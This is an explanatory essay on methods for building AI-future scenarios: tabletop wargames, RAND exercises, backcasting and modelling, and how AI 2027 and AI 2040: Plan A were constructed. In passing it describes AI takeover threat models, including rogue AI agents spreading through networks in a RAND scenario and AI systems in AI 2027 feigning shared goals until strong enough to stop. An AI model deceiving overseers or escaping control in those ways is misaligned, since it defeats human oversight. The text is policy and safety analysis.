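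The starting point also affects how to read the results. Every game includes cyberattacks, which is unsurprising because every game begins just after China has stolen an American AI model. Most games end with superintelligence, which is also unsurprising because two countries have a superhuman coder at the start. The differences between games are more informative. In some, the governments barely react and the leading company takes over much of their power. In others, China invades Taiwan, and a few games have ended in a world war.

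Kokotajlo describes one game in Jasmine Sun's interview *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025). Some players asked their very capable AI systems to invent a reliable lie detector, and the organisers decided this was probably possible. The detector solved a problem in the treaty talks, because each side could regularly ask the other's leaders whether anyone was cheating. But the American president also used it to test officials' loyalty. Several failed, and a coup and countercoup followed.

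Kokotajlo says that the organisers had not thought of this. Tabletop exercises are probably best at finding overlooked moves, and a single game is enough to find one. An author backcasting from the audit treaty could now add a branch in which governments verify compliance by questioning people as well as inspecting data centres. But the game is not evidence that AI could build such a device. The organisers allowed it, and both the treaty and the coup depended on that ruling.

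### RAND's "Day After" exercises

The organisers of a "Day After" exercise choose a disaster in advance and ask the players to respond to it. RAND developed the format in the early 1990s to study the spread of nuclear weapons. In the full exercise, players deal with the crisis as it develops, then return to the present and discuss what governments should do before it happens. This last stage is a short backcast from an unwanted end-state.

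*"The Day After ..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) reports on four series of exercises with more than 200 participants from the American government, the military, the press and research organisations. In each series, someone used nuclear weapons or central control over them broke down. The aim was to survey what policy experts in Washington thought, not to estimate how likely these events were.

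Most participants in the exercises thought that existing US military plans would be seriously deficient against an enemy with even a few nuclear weapons. Those plans were based on the US response to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, when it moved a huge force to the region. Millot and colleagues concluded that American forces would need to operate from beyond the enemy's missile range, or without relying on fixed bases.

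In 1995 RAND applied the format to attacks on computer networks, using a conflict between Iran and the US. Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996), in *Strategic Information Warfare*, looked for a statistical consensus on how serious the threat was and found none, but they noticed that people almost always became more worried during the exercise, as they had themselves. Perhaps everyone was learning about a real danger, but spending hours imagining a disaster in detail might worry people even if the danger were small.

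RAND's recent exercises on AGI use a shorter version of the format. Each lasts two hours, has 10 to 16 players and requires no preparation. Girven, one of the researchers involved, says the team ran 52 of them in about a year, covering nine scenarios. Players usually act as the president's senior national security advisers, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The crisis happens 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. Only some of these exercises include the return to the present.

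In the first turn of the Robot Insurgency scenario, the players learn that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They do not know who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that AI agents beyond anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide. After each briefing, the players discuss what the president should do. At the end, the facilitator asks them to reconsider their first response.

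RAND ran this scenario four times in 2025. In the first turn, the best plan depended on who was responsible for the attack. If China had launched it, players wanted to prepare for a confrontation, perhaps over Taiwan. If AI agents had acted alone, players wanted China's help in containing them quickly. The US could hardly do both, so players wanted better ways to trace AI-run attacks and looked for steps that would help in either case, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

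In one run, players noticed that their response required close coordination with companies and allies, but the AI agents had probably compromised the communication networks needed for it. Two groups that worked backwards from the crisis considered putting shutdown switches in robots and other connected machines, and discussed the risks to security and civil rights. Some players thought the switches would have to be physical, because an AI agent might control the software.

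These discoveries are useful regardless of how many groups made them. The results are less useful for predicting what an American government would do. By RAND's count, 33 of the 50 players were analysts from RAND or other organisations, and only one of the four groups consisted entirely of current and former officials. The researchers also made small changes to the scenario between runs.

A second scenario shows more clearly how much the choice of players can matter. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which American intelligence agencies report that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within a year. Later in the scenario, an American company announces that it has already reached AGI and asks the government for support. Players who worried mainly about falling behind China wanted to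 speed up American development or hold China back, while those who worried more about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. An organiser could probably change a group's recommendation by inviting more of one kind of player.

Girven describes the goal of RAND's exercises as "not prediction but preparedness", and Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. But planners with limited money still have to choose which dangers to prepare for, and the exercises give them little help. People who have just spent two hours on rogue AI agents will naturally ask for tools against them. Likewise, the proposals in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) include better biological surveillance.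 Neither set of proposals shows whether the tools or the surveillance would do more good.

Repeating an exercise with one thing changed could help a little. Smith and colleagues suggest running Robot Insurgency again with players who can quickly trace the attack. If these players still choose conflicting plans, faster tracing may be less valuable than the first groups thought. The comparison would need several groups with fast tracing and several without it, because a difference between the players could easily look like an effect of the tracing.

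### Writing one period at a time

A writer can also run a simulation alone and, as in a game, does not fix the ending in advance. The writer describes the next few months or the next year, treats that description as settled, and then describes what would most likely happen next given everything so far. The writer repeats this step until the scenario reaches its final date.

Kokotajlo used this method for *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), a year-by-year account of AI from 2022 to 2026 that turned out to be fairly accurate. In the interview with Sun, he recalls that it grew out of a workshop held by AI Impacts, a small think tank, where people wrote short descriptions of the future. He then worked half-time for roughly two months to expand the piece, though he says his memory of this is hazy.

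People at the workshop understood the task differently. Kokotajlo and some others wrote timelines with dated events. Many wrote something closer to fiction, such as a day in the life of a person in 2035 who talks to an AI husband. Kokotajlo thinks the main difference is the author's purpose. Most fiction is meant to entertain or prove a point, whereas a scenario forecast is the author's best guess about what will happen. He thinks it's risky to learn from fiction because its authors often aren't trying to represent reality correctly.

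Readers can check the dates in a scenario, though not its author's purpose. If a scenario puts an event in 2026 and it doesn't happen that year, the author was wrong about it. The story about the AI husband makes few claims that could be proved wrong this way. Kokotajlo suspects that some experts avoid writing scenarios because nobody can later criticise a prediction they never wrote down.

Writing in chronological order also leads authors to consider consequences they would otherwise miss. Once *What 2026 Looks Like* had large numbers of people talking to chatbots, Kokotajlo had to consider how the chatbots would reply when asked about their own feelings and opinions. He guessed that companies would train them to give bland, approved answers, and that users would then demand more personality. In an unpublished scenario he wrote while working at OpenAI, one company pulled ahead, and he realised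 that its rivals would then have a selfish reason to call for safety rules.

Choosing the most likely next step each time does not necessarily produce the most likely scenario. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the US passes no major AI law next year, and that without a law, no single outcome for the following year is more than 30 percent likely. If the US does pass a law, there is a 90 percent chance that AI development slows. The writer picks "no law" and then one of the outcomes that could follow, a path with at most an 18 percent chance (0.6 × 0.3). The path with a law and a slowdown has a 36 percent chance (0.4 × 0.9), but the writer ruled it out at the first step.

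The method also tends to leave out surprises. If a major surprise has a 20 percent chance in any given year, it is never the most likely next step, yet the chance of at least one in five years is about 67 percent. A writer could deal with this by occasionally rolling dice, as the facilitators of Intelligence Rising do, or by asking other people what they would do next.

Other people are especially helpful when the story depends on secrets. A lone writer knows what each side is hiding, so it takes effort to write a president who is mistaken about China's plans. In a game, the person playing the president doesn't know those plans. The writing of AI 2027 paused for war games when it reached the most turbulent part of the story.

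## Ways of combining backward and forward reasoning

The audit timetable gives a latest start for every step, but its author has to take the growth of AI as given. The toy model of AI research simulates that growth but leaves out lawmaking and the training of auditors. An author needs to combine the two to find out whether the auditors would be ready in time. Researchers have tried several ways of combining backward and forward reasoning, mostly in work on water, forests and climate.

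| Design | Order of work | Result | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backcasting inside fixed scenarios | Write several forward scenarios, then backcast to the same end-state within each | Steps that appear in every backcast | The planner cannot control the wider world |
| Back, then forward | Backcast from a distant scenario to a nearer date, then reason forward again | A nearer version of the scenario | A good scenario exists but is too distant to act on |
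| Story and simulation | Write a story, model it, revise the story and repeat | One account in words and numbers | A credible model exists and readers want both |
| Searching a model | Fix the end-state and its path, then vary the model's parameters | The assumptions under which the end-state is reachable | The end-state has a date and the model is quick to run |

### Backcasting inside fixed scenarios

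A government that wants AI audits can't control how fast AI improves elsewhere or whether its rivals will cooperate. It can write a few scenarios that vary these factors, treat each scenario as fixed, and backcast from the audits within it. A step that appears in every backcast is a safer first step than one that only makes sense if, for example, the US and China cooperate.

SCENES, an EU-funded project on the future of Europe's fresh water, worked this way between 2007 and 2010. *Combining participative backcasting and exploratory scenario development* (Kok, van Vliet and colleagues, 2011) describes a panel of about 35 people from companies, government, science and campaign groups. Roughly 15 of them came to each workshop, along with a similar number of the project's own experts. They rewrote four existing United Nations scenarios until little of the original text was left.

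The new scenarios ran to 2050. In Economy First, markets and innovations spread but water use increases, and pollution incidents cause a public outcry towards the 2040s. In Fortress Europe, crises and terrorism lead the EU to close its borders and aim for self-sufficiency. In Policy Rules, EU policy slowly becomes less effective, then recovers when climate change has severe effects after 2030. In Sustainability Eventually, Europe moves towards local government and a simpler way of life.

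In January 2010, four groups met in Paris for three days and took one scenario each. The organisers asked them to treat it as final and to work through five steps:

1. Adapt a shared end-point, "sustainable management, supply and use of water", to the scenario.
2. List the obstacles and opportunities that the scenario creates.
3. Set milestones and put them in order.
4. Choose policy actions and say who would take them.
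5. Group the actions into strategies and judge which would also work in the other scenarios.

The groups produced 243 items, of which 172 were actions or milestones and the rest obstacles or opportunities. The Fortress Europe group listed the most obstacles. Every group also qualified the end-point, so a step that appears in all four backcasts leads to four slightly different goals. In Economy First, for example, water had to be sustainable only as far as economic interests allowed.

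The project then looked for elements that would be effective in every scenario. Each group assessed its own strategies against the other scenarios, the whole workshop suggested candidates, and the researchers later compared the backcasts in detail. These three analyses produced 15 "robust elements", more than the researchers had expected. They include water pricing and other economic instruments, water-saving strategies, flood prevention and investment in technology, but only awareness-raising appeared in all three analyses.

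Some of these 15 items, such as lack of money and weak governance, are obstacles that appeared in every scenario, not measures. Nobody tested the rest except by discussion, so it would be too generous to say they worked in all four futures. Kok and colleagues concede that none seems fully robust, because the timing, the responsible actor or the source of money differs between backcasts. New technology appears in all four but means something very different in each.

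A stricter test would require the same actor to take the same action at about the same time, which would rule out anything as vague as "Countries cooperate on AI." "Governments fund research on methods for testing AI models by 2028" could pass, because auditors need those methods in both a friendly world and a hostile one.

Thirteen stakeholders answered a questionnaire at the end. Eleven were satisfied with the exploratory scenarios, but only seven with the robust strategies. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the outcome 4.4 for representing their own ideas, the backcasts 4.2 for usefulness in planning, and what they had learned 3.2 for usefulness to European water management. One was confused by starting from a desired end-point while working inside an exploratory scenario. Another found the strategies too general, and the researchers similarly found the results specific about dates and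 durations but vague about who would do what.

The groups also drifted from the scenarios they were supposed to treat as fixed. The Economy First backcast relies on awareness-raising that the scenario doesn't contain. The Sustainability Eventually scenario describes a split between countries with plenty of water and countries without, which its backcast omits. Some of the drift was optimistic, but the backcasts were more pessimistic than the scenarios about the EU's main water law. Kok and colleagues recommend checking the backcasts and scenarios against each other and allowing more time for backcasting.

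They also found that this design works best with scenarios that differ from the present in a few important ways. If a scenario breaks with most current trends, they suggest backcasting without a long exploratory stage first. For AI audits, a scenario of slower progress and tense diplomacy would be workable, but if superintelligence arrived in 2028, the planner couldn't be sure that legislatures would still exist to pass the law.

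### Going back and then forward

The US Forest Service had four scenarios of North American forests in 2090. It wanted to use them to judge which emerging issues deserved attention, but 2090 was far beyond its planning period. In *Transition Scenarios via Backcasting*, Hines, Schutte and Romero explain how they produced 2035 versions of these scenarios instead of starting again.

They backcast three of the four scenarios. The remaining one continued current trends, and they expected those trends to break down by about 2035, so they only extended it from the present to that year. They described each of the others by 12 categories of drivers, such as social values, the economy and the way forest agencies fight fires. For each driver they did the following:

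1. Take its state in the 2090 scenario.
2. Imagine a state in 2060 that could have led there.
3. Imagine a state in 2035 that could have led to the one in 2060.
4. Go forward again from 2035 through 2060 to 2090, and adjust any change that seems implausible.
5. Repeat this for the other scenarios and check that the paths still differ from one another.

This gave 36 paths, and the new scenarios drew on the 2035 states. In a shorter account, Hines describes the forward step as forecasting from 2035 to 2060 and comparing the forecasts for plausibility.

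In the bleakest scenario, the military has completely taken over forest firefighting by 2090. In 2060 it is a permanent partner of the forest agencies, and in 2035 other agencies give temporary help. Each earlier state could plausibly precede the later one, and the path also makes sense forwards, because temporary help in a long emergency can easily become permanent.

Sometimes a path makes sense in only one direction. Suppose that independent auditors have full access to AI developers' records in 2035. In 2031, developers might have voluntarily shown some records to government testers, and in 2028 they might have published only their own test results. This history is reasonable when told backwards, but someone starting from 2028 would probably expect developers to keep publishing only their own results, because nothing in the story makes them do more. Reasoning forward shows where the path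 needs a cause, such as a new law.

Hines and colleagues had the same team reason in both directions, which weakens the test because people who have just decided what 2060 looks like are not really forecasting it from 2035. A better test would give the 2035 description to someone who has not seen the later ones and ask them what happens next.

Their listed steps also start the forward test in 2035, so the test doesn't check whether the world can get from today to the conditions each scenario assumes for that year. By 2035 the temperature has risen by 2.5°C in the bleakest scenario and by 1.2°C in the scenario based on changing values. The climate responds too slowly for two histories with the same starting point to differ by 1.3°C in under twenty years. An author adapting this design for AI should run the forward test from the present, particularly for anything with a measured trend, such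 as computing power.

The design is cheap and lets an organisation keep scenarios its staff already know. Hines and colleagues say it is not yet clear how useful the results will be in practice.

### Story and simulation

In story and simulation (SAS), a panel writes a story, modellers turn it into numerical inputs and run a model, and the panel revises the story in light of the results. They then repeat the cycle. *The SAS Approach* (Alcamo, 2008) drew the procedure from several large environmental projects.

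One was the World Water Vision, which described the world's fresh water in 2025. Some members of its 17-person panel wanted stories that the public could follow, while others wanted numbers for scientists and engineers. The panel produced both, and went through the whole cycle twice. The stories carried the main message and the models supported them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) relied more on models in its emission scenarios, because climate researchers needed figures for future greenhouse gases. Six models produced the figures, and the stories mainly explained the choice of inputs.

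Turning a storyline into model inputs takes a lot of judgement. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) warns that a detailed storyline can have several equally plausible interpretations. Suppose a storyline includes the claim that AI "greatly increases the return to research effort". One modeller might set the toy model's λ, the return to research effort, at 0.6 and another at 0.75, and both could claim to have followed the storyline. With the other settings used earlier, growth runs away after 179 months when λ is 0.6 and after 75 months when it is 0.75.

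Stories and models can disagree about the same place. *Combining two approaches of integrated scenario development to combat desertification* (Kok and van Delden, 2009) compared stories from local workshops with a computer model of land, water and farming in the Guadalentín, a dry river basin in south-eastern Spain. Farmers said the area "would be doomed" without water from a planned canal, but in the model more than 75 percent of irrigated farming could stay profitable without it.

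Both could be right. The farmers had also argued that farming had lost its social standing, and workshop participants expected people leaving the countryside to prompt others to follow. The model did not include this effect. Its result is evidence against the claim that water shortage alone would ruin most farms, but a profitable farm can still close because nobody wants to run it.

When a story and a model conflict, the team has to find the assumption behind the difference before deciding what to change. If the people in a story use more water than the region has, the writers should change the story. If the story depends on a cause that is missing from the model, the modellers should add it or accept that they can't use the model to settle the disagreement.

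When the story and the simulation disagree, teams usually change the story. *New outlooks in traceability and consistency of integrated scenarios* (Kosow, 2015) describes the standard cycle, in which the team revises the stories after the simulation, adapts the inputs to them and runs the model again. No step involves rewriting the model's equations, probably partly because a large model takes years to build. The environmental research institute SEI observes that the method seems to have been designed for projects that already have a model. *A “Scope, Simulation and Story” approach to identify future spatial development scenarios* (Roman, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2025) notes that planners typically use models only to evaluate scenarios they have already written.

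Kosow points out that a model can check only the parts of a story it represents. Participants in the workshops in Spain spent a great deal of time on happiness, status and cultural identity, which the researchers struggled to turn into model inputs. The European Environment Agency's *Land-use scenarios for Europe* (2007) defends stories because they can include events that even the best models leave out. Writers lose this advantage if they remove whatever the model cannot reproduce.

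Even within its scope, modelling doesn't guarantee a consistent story. Kosow reports that two researchers later reconstructed the assumptions behind the IPCC's storylines and found that the storylines varied widely in internal consistency. Several fully consistent combinations of assumptions had never been used as scenarios.

For AI audits, the story and the simulation should each be used to correct the other. In the simulation with λ at 0.75, AI software is about 57 times better at the end of 2032 than when AI took over AI research four years earlier. Writers who had imagined people reading training records by hand would have to give the auditors AI tools. But if the law in the story forbids developers to use a new model, even internally, before an audit, better software no longer speeds up research immediately, and the modellers would have to add that delay to the equations.

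The approach suits a project with a credible model, a mixed audience and plenty of time. Kok and van Delden warn that both halves require substantial resources. Their work took years, and the wider project completed its series of workshops in only two of four regions.

### Searching a model for a reachable end-state

A modeller can also start with the end-state and ask which assumptions would allow it. This is the search for important parameters described earlier, with a deadline taken from a backcast.

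Suppose work on the audits starts at the end of 2026 and proceeds one step at a time. It takes nine years, including the first full year of audits. Suppose also that AI takes over AI research at the end of 2028. The audit work then finishes 84 months later.

In the toy model, β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. With β at 0.5, λ at 0.75 and a first doubling of 12 months, growth runs away after about 75 months, in April 2035. By then the auditors have been working for less than four months. The end-state requires a full year of audits and no superintelligence when that year ends, so it cannot be reached under these assumptions.

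The modeller can now find the highest λ that would leave enough time. If the first doubling takes $T_1$ months and the path finishes in month *M*, growth must not run away before then:

$$\frac{T_1}{1 - 2^{-(\lambda-\beta)}} \geq M \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad \lambda - \beta \leq \log_2 \frac{M}{M - T_1}$$

(If λ is no larger than β, growth never runs away.) With the audit figures, the right-hand side is log₂(84/72), or about 0.22, so λ can be at most about 0.72.

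That limit is lenient because under it the end-state fails only when growth becomes infinite. If a thousandfold improvement in software is enough for superintelligence, the limit falls to about 0.62. The author therefore has to define "no superintelligence" as a threshold on some quantity in the model, and choose that threshold before seeing which one gives the preferred result.

A full search also varies the other parameters. With the ranges used earlier for the toy model, growth should run away before month 84 in about 110 of 1,000 random combinations. The length of the first doubling did not affect whether growth accelerated, but it strongly affects whether growth runs away before month 84. This happens in about 31 percent of the combinations if the first doubling takes 6 months, the shortest time in the range, and in almost none if it takes 24 months, the longest.

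Someone who thinks λ is about 0.75 can respond in three ways: by shortening the path, slowing the dynamics or changing the end-state. The table shows the effects of the first two.

| Response | First full year of audits ends | Growth runs away if λ is 0.75 | Highest λ at which the audits come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 84 | Month 75 | 0.72 |
| Shorten the path to seven years | Month 60 | Month 75 | 0.82 |
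| Slow research by a fifth | Month 84 | Month 94 | 0.78 |
| Do both | Month 60 | Month 94 | 0.91 |

The author can shorten the path to seven years by having work on the law run in parallel with work on the test methods and standards. The first full year of audits then ends in December 2033. Growth still runs away 15 months later, in April 2035, which breaks the condition that no superintelligence exists at the end of that year. Finishing early helps only if the auditors can then hold back dangerous models, including those that developers use for their own research. The author has to include that power in both the law and the simulation model.

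**The author can slow the dynamics.** If research goes a fifth slower from the takeover onwards, the first doubling takes 15 months and growth runs away ten months after the audit path finishes. Governments might do this by limiting the computing power available for AI experiments. But a limit needs a law, inspectors and probably an agreement between rivals, so the author has to backcast from it as well to show how it could come about.

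In the toy model, a complete halt to research for nine months would also be enough, and it would work equally well at any time before growth runs away. In reality, a late halt would be much harder to keep. Nine months before growth runs away, software doubles about every six weeks, so a developer who secretly kept working for six weeks would have software twice as good as everyone else's.

If the author decides that audits of every large run cannot arrive in time, they could **change the end-state** to a temporary ban on runs above a certain size. Inspectors would then need to measure computing power, which is probably easier than judging whether a model is safe. The ban might still serve the original purpose of keeping dangerous models out of use. The author should present it as a new end-state and repeat the backcast, because the path no longer includes the test methods, the standards or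 most of the auditors.

The best response depends on what people can do. The search can show that saving two years on the path raises the limit on λ more than a one-fifth slowdown does, but not which of the two a legislature would accept.

### Adjusting the dynamics to get the wanted ending

Authors who combine backward and forward reasoning are prone to adjusting the model until it produces the ending they want. For example, an author who wants the audits to succeed runs the model with λ at 0.75, and the audits fail. They also fail at 0.74 and 0.73, but at 0.72 they succeed with less than a month to spare. The author then writes in the published scenario that "a model of AI research with λ at 0.72" supports the plan. Every calculation is correct, but the model provides no support because the author chose λ to fit the plan.

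An author who wants a frightening scenario can do the same in the other direction. This can happen without dishonesty, because people tend to look for mistakes when they dislike a result and stop when they like it. If an author corrects three real errors that made the audits late but never looks for errors that made them early, the model becomes biased even though each correction was justified.

Searching for the limit on λ uses the same calculations but is quite different, because the result is conditional. It shows that the audits can come first if λ is no higher than 0.72. It is a mistake to drop that condition and present 0.72 as an estimate of how AI research works.

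From the finished scenario alone, a reader can hardly tell the two apart. Kosow argues that outsiders can judge a scenario only if its makers disclose how they built it, including expert guesses, errors and detours. Researchers widely endorse this standard but rarely meet it. For combined work, a few records would expose most adjustments:

- **The starting values.** A dated list of parameters and ranges from before the first combined run, with the evidence for each. If λ was 0.75 in March and 0.72 in the published version, readers can ask what the author learned in between.
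- **Every run.** A log that includes the discarded runs. Three failures followed by one narrow success look very different from one success.
- **Every change after a comparison.** A note of whether the author changed the story, the inputs or the equations, and why. If the story always ends up closer to the author's hopes, the reasons deserve a second look.
- **Each version of the end-state.** Otherwise an author can quietly replace "every large run" with "most large runs" and report success.

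A colleague who doesn't know which ending the author wants could also choose the parameters, or decide whether each proposed correction is justified. This is harder to arrange in a small team, where everyone usually knows the intended ending.

The easiest safeguard is to publish the limit next to the chosen value. If a scenario's audits succeed only when λ is at most 0.72, and the author has set λ at 0.72, readers can ask whether the author chose that value to make the audits succeed.

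## How AI 2027 and AI 2040: Plan A were constructed

Members of the AI Futures Project have described in some detail how they made their two scenarios, including parts they now regret. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander published *AI 2027* in April 2025 as a forecast. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, recommends a course of action to the US government. Both stories run forward from the present, but the writers decided some things in each story in advance.

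### Writing AI 2027

AI 2027 was written one period at a time, starting with the period up to the middle of 2025 and continuing until the story reached an ending. The authors then scrapped that draft and wrote the story again. They say they were not trying to reach any particular ending. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts on AI policy and dozens on the technology. Alexander then rewrote the text in a livelier style.

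AI 2027 rests on less evidence as its story goes on. For 2025 and 2026, it mostly extends existing trends in computing power, training methods and test scores. In 2027, AI starts to speed up AI research considerably, so the scenario also relies on estimates of how much this would change those trends. During that year, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming humans at everything. According to AI 2027, this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, so it might take anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

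The year 2027 did not come out of the writing. Kokotajlo later went over the history with Lifland, as well as they could remember it. They had first put AGI in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median, the year by which he thought it as likely as not to have arrived. He based it on arguments about how much AI would gain from more training as an agent, and on a very crude early version of what became the timelines model. For months afterwards, the authors worked on the story and the supporting research in parallel and revised each in the light of the other. The research affected the story to very different degrees:

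| Research topic | Effect on the story |
|---|---|
| When AGI arrives | Mostly a check. It moved Kokotajlo's median to 2028, but the authors kept 2027 in the story. |
| Takeoff | It supplied the milestones and how much AI speeds up research at each. The authors are unsure whether it changed the pace. |
| Computing power | The figures went straight into the story. |
| What AI systems want | Early drafts led the authors to give the AI systems goals that help with almost any purpose, such as gaining power. |
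| Security | It confirmed that China would probably manage to steal an American model. |

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide for business executives, reports that the other authors' medians ranged from 2031 to 2035 when they finished AI 2027. The authors still thought 2027 was the most likely single year. This is consistent with a later median, because each year after 2027 can be less likely than 2027 even if those years are more likely in total. They considered moving the story back a year, but decided this would take a lot of time and hardly change its implications. Kokotajlo says they would have rewritten it if the model had made 2027 look implausible.

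The ending was therefore open, but the date of the most important milestone was fixed. The account of 2025 and 2026 had to leave AI almost ready to automate research by early 2027. As with any completed backcast, even a convincing account of those years is only weak evidence for the date.

### The more hopeful ending

The authors wrote the "race" ending of AI 2027 first. In it, the US and China compete too hard to slow down, and AI systems pretend to share people's goals until they are powerful enough to stop pretending. The authors then added a "slowdown" branch, which starts from roughly the same premises, because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. They reworked this branch several times. It is hopeful only compared with the race ending. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, describe the scenario's two endings as human extinction and an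 irreversible concentration of power.

The slowdown ending is a normative scenario because the authors chose the kind of outcome they wanted before writing it, even though they wrote it forwards. This makes the two endings hard to compare. The whole difference between them can be attributed to the decision at the branch point only if everything else stays the same, and the authors claim only that the premises are "roughly" the same. The technical problems may have become a little easier and the officials a little wiser with each revision, as when a model is adjusted to produce the wanted ending.

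### Testing policies inside a scenario

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), which the AI Futures Project wrote while working on Plan A, explains why Plan A presents a policy as a story. It argues that anyone with a plan for advanced AI should try to write a plausible scenario in which the plan makes the world better. If they can't, something is probably wrong with the plan.

Suppose someone wants the government to retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI, as it has after earlier waves of automation. To write the scenario, they have to decide which jobs these workers move to, whether there are enough of those jobs, and how long it takes before AI can do them as well. Someone who wants the US to beat China to AGI has to decide what the US does with a one-year lead, since "win the race" leaves that open. The US could sabotage Chinese laboratories, sell China access to its AI, or simply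 enjoy the economic growth until China catches up.

A policy can also be sensible but irrelevant to the main danger. In AI 2027, the leading American company has an AI system that speeds up its research 50-fold, but the company is unsure whether the system shares its goals. If it keeps using the system, it may lose control, and if it stops, a Chinese rival two months behind will take the lead. A law that makes developers pay for the harm their AI causes might have prevented some careless releases before then, but would hardly affect this decision. Defenders of the law can reply that it was never meant to solve this problem. The authors accept that, and suggest that these defenders describe a future in which the law does matter and ask how likely that future is.

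The authors recommend checking repeatedly whether the world of the story is "in equilibrium", meaning that everyone is already doing what best serves their interests, given what the others are doing. A treaty often fails this check because the writer forgot that both sides would look for ways to cheat. Tabletop exercises help, since each player looks after the interests of one government or company. One reader objected that national leaders often act on ego or whim, and that a public insult from Beijing could change American policy more than any shift in incentives. The authors allow for irrational behaviour but want the writer to give a reason for it.

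Passing the test proves little. The authors compare it to requiring construction firms to submit blueprints. A city can reasonably reject a firm that has no blueprint, but a good blueprint isn't enough to win the contract. They also admit that scenarios have drawbacks. Readers may argue about details that don't matter, busy officials may not have time to read them, and writers may become too confident or too attached to one future. A policy should therefore also work in futures that its author considers less likely.

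Kokotajlo would like to go further and have opponents try to break each plan. On a Lawfare podcast in August 2026, he gave the example of the Battle of Midway in 1942. In one of Japan's war games before the battle, the player commanding the American fleet had it wait to the north and wrecked the Japanese fleet. The planners dismissed the result because they thought the Americans didn't know the Japanese fleet was coming. The Americans did know, and they did much the same thing in the real battle.

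### One government that chooses well

The AI Futures Project announced *AI 2040: Plan A* as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Hamamoto, Larsen started the project and had the final say over its content. The other authors are Dean, Lifland, Kokotajlo, Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt. The scenario is 90 pages long and has more than a dozen supplements.

Alexander, who rewrote some passages of *AI 2040: Plan A* but is not an author this time, explains its main rule in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) on Astral Codex Ten. In the scenario, America is wise "by narrative fiat", but its rivals have to behave believably, which includes thwarting America when they have a reason to.

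AI 2040: Plan A also uses a default date chosen in advance, with superintelligence arriving in 2030 if governments do not act. Kokotajlo explained on the Lawfare podcast that 2030 was Larsen's median estimate. Kokotajlo himself expected superintelligence sooner, but the project had already written a scenario for 2027 and wanted to cover a range of dates.

In the story, Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little, and AI is the dominant issue in the 2028 election. In 2029 the president proposes a deal to China, China accepts, and both countries stop training new models. Research resumes in 2030 under shared rules, including one that makes nearly all AI research public. AI improves gradually until 2035, when it matches top experts in every field and governments pause development again. A careful move to superintelligence begins in 2040.

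The date in the title is partly a storytelling choice. Alexander writes that the AI systems begin the final step so soon for "narrative flow", and that people should give them until 2100 if they need that long to be sure it is safe.

| Part of the story | AI 2027 | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Default date | Set in advance from Kokotajlo's median, then checked against a model | Set in advance from Larsen's median |
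| American decisions | Run forward: whatever seemed most likely | Stipulated: whatever the authors recommend |
| Other countries' decisions | Run forward | Run forward, in response to a wise America |
| Computing power and the economy | Run forward, partly with models | Run forward, partly with models |
| Ending | Open in the race branch, chosen as more hopeful in the slowdown branch | Chosen: a safe route to superintelligence |

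The parts that come from models can change a lot between versions. In July 2026, Alexander reported that each American in the story would receive a yearly dividend from AI of $25,000 in 2033, rising to $1.6 million in 2035. In the version Hamamoto read in October, payments started at $45,000 in 2032 and reached about $1 million in 2035. The authors are unsure of such figures but confident that AI would transform the economy.

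Plan A also makes an exception to its own equilibrium test by having the American government follow the plan's recommendations regardless of its incentives. Plan A acknowledges this, but the exception means the scenario can test only whether the plan would work if the US adopted it and stuck to it through several elections, not whether the US would do so.

### What the deal with China depends on

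The authors spent much of their effort working out why China would accept an enforced tie in the AI race. In the story, Beijing shares Washington's worries about job losses, unrest and uncontrollable AI. It is also losing the race and fears what the US would do with superintelligence, so a tie would improve its position.

Neither side trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate the existing ones and move them into data centres that both can inspect. This is less difficult than it sounds, because only a few factories make advanced chips and the largest data centres are hard to hide. The support for each condition varies:

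| Condition | Support |
|---|---|
| The US proposes the deal | None. The authors stipulate it. |
| China accepts | An argument from China's interests |
| Inspectors find nearly all the chips | A supplement on covert projects, which Alexander cites for an estimate of 98.5 percent |
| Each side can monitor the other's data centres | A supplement on verification, describing technology that would take one to two years to get ready |
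| A secret project can't win the race | Calculations suggesting that one using the hidden chips would need more than a decade |
| The deal lasts long enough | Estimates of its chance of breaking down, in another supplement |

The last two conditions explain why AI keeps improving during the deal. Alexander points out that the START nuclear treaties between the US and Russia lasted a few decades, but the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. The authors expect any agreement to fail eventually, so they want to make progress on safety while it holds. A complete halt would leave researchers with weaker AI to study and to help them.

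However, a breakdown becomes more dangerous the longer the deal lasts, because the world keeps building chips. Kokotajlo's rough guess is that ten times as much computing power makes AI research about three times as fast, so a hundred times as much makes it about ten times as fast. At that speed, a takeoff that would have taken a year at the start of the deal would take about five weeks.

Plan A therefore includes a way to destroy the new data centres if the deal collapses. Each government can trigger switches that disable them. In case the switches fail, China builds its data centres in Canada and the US builds its own in Mongolia. In a conflict, each side could easily seize the other's data centres, and the owner would rather destroy them than have them seized. Kokotajlo says that Plan A could omit this arrangement but would be riskier without it.

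### A step the authors added backwards

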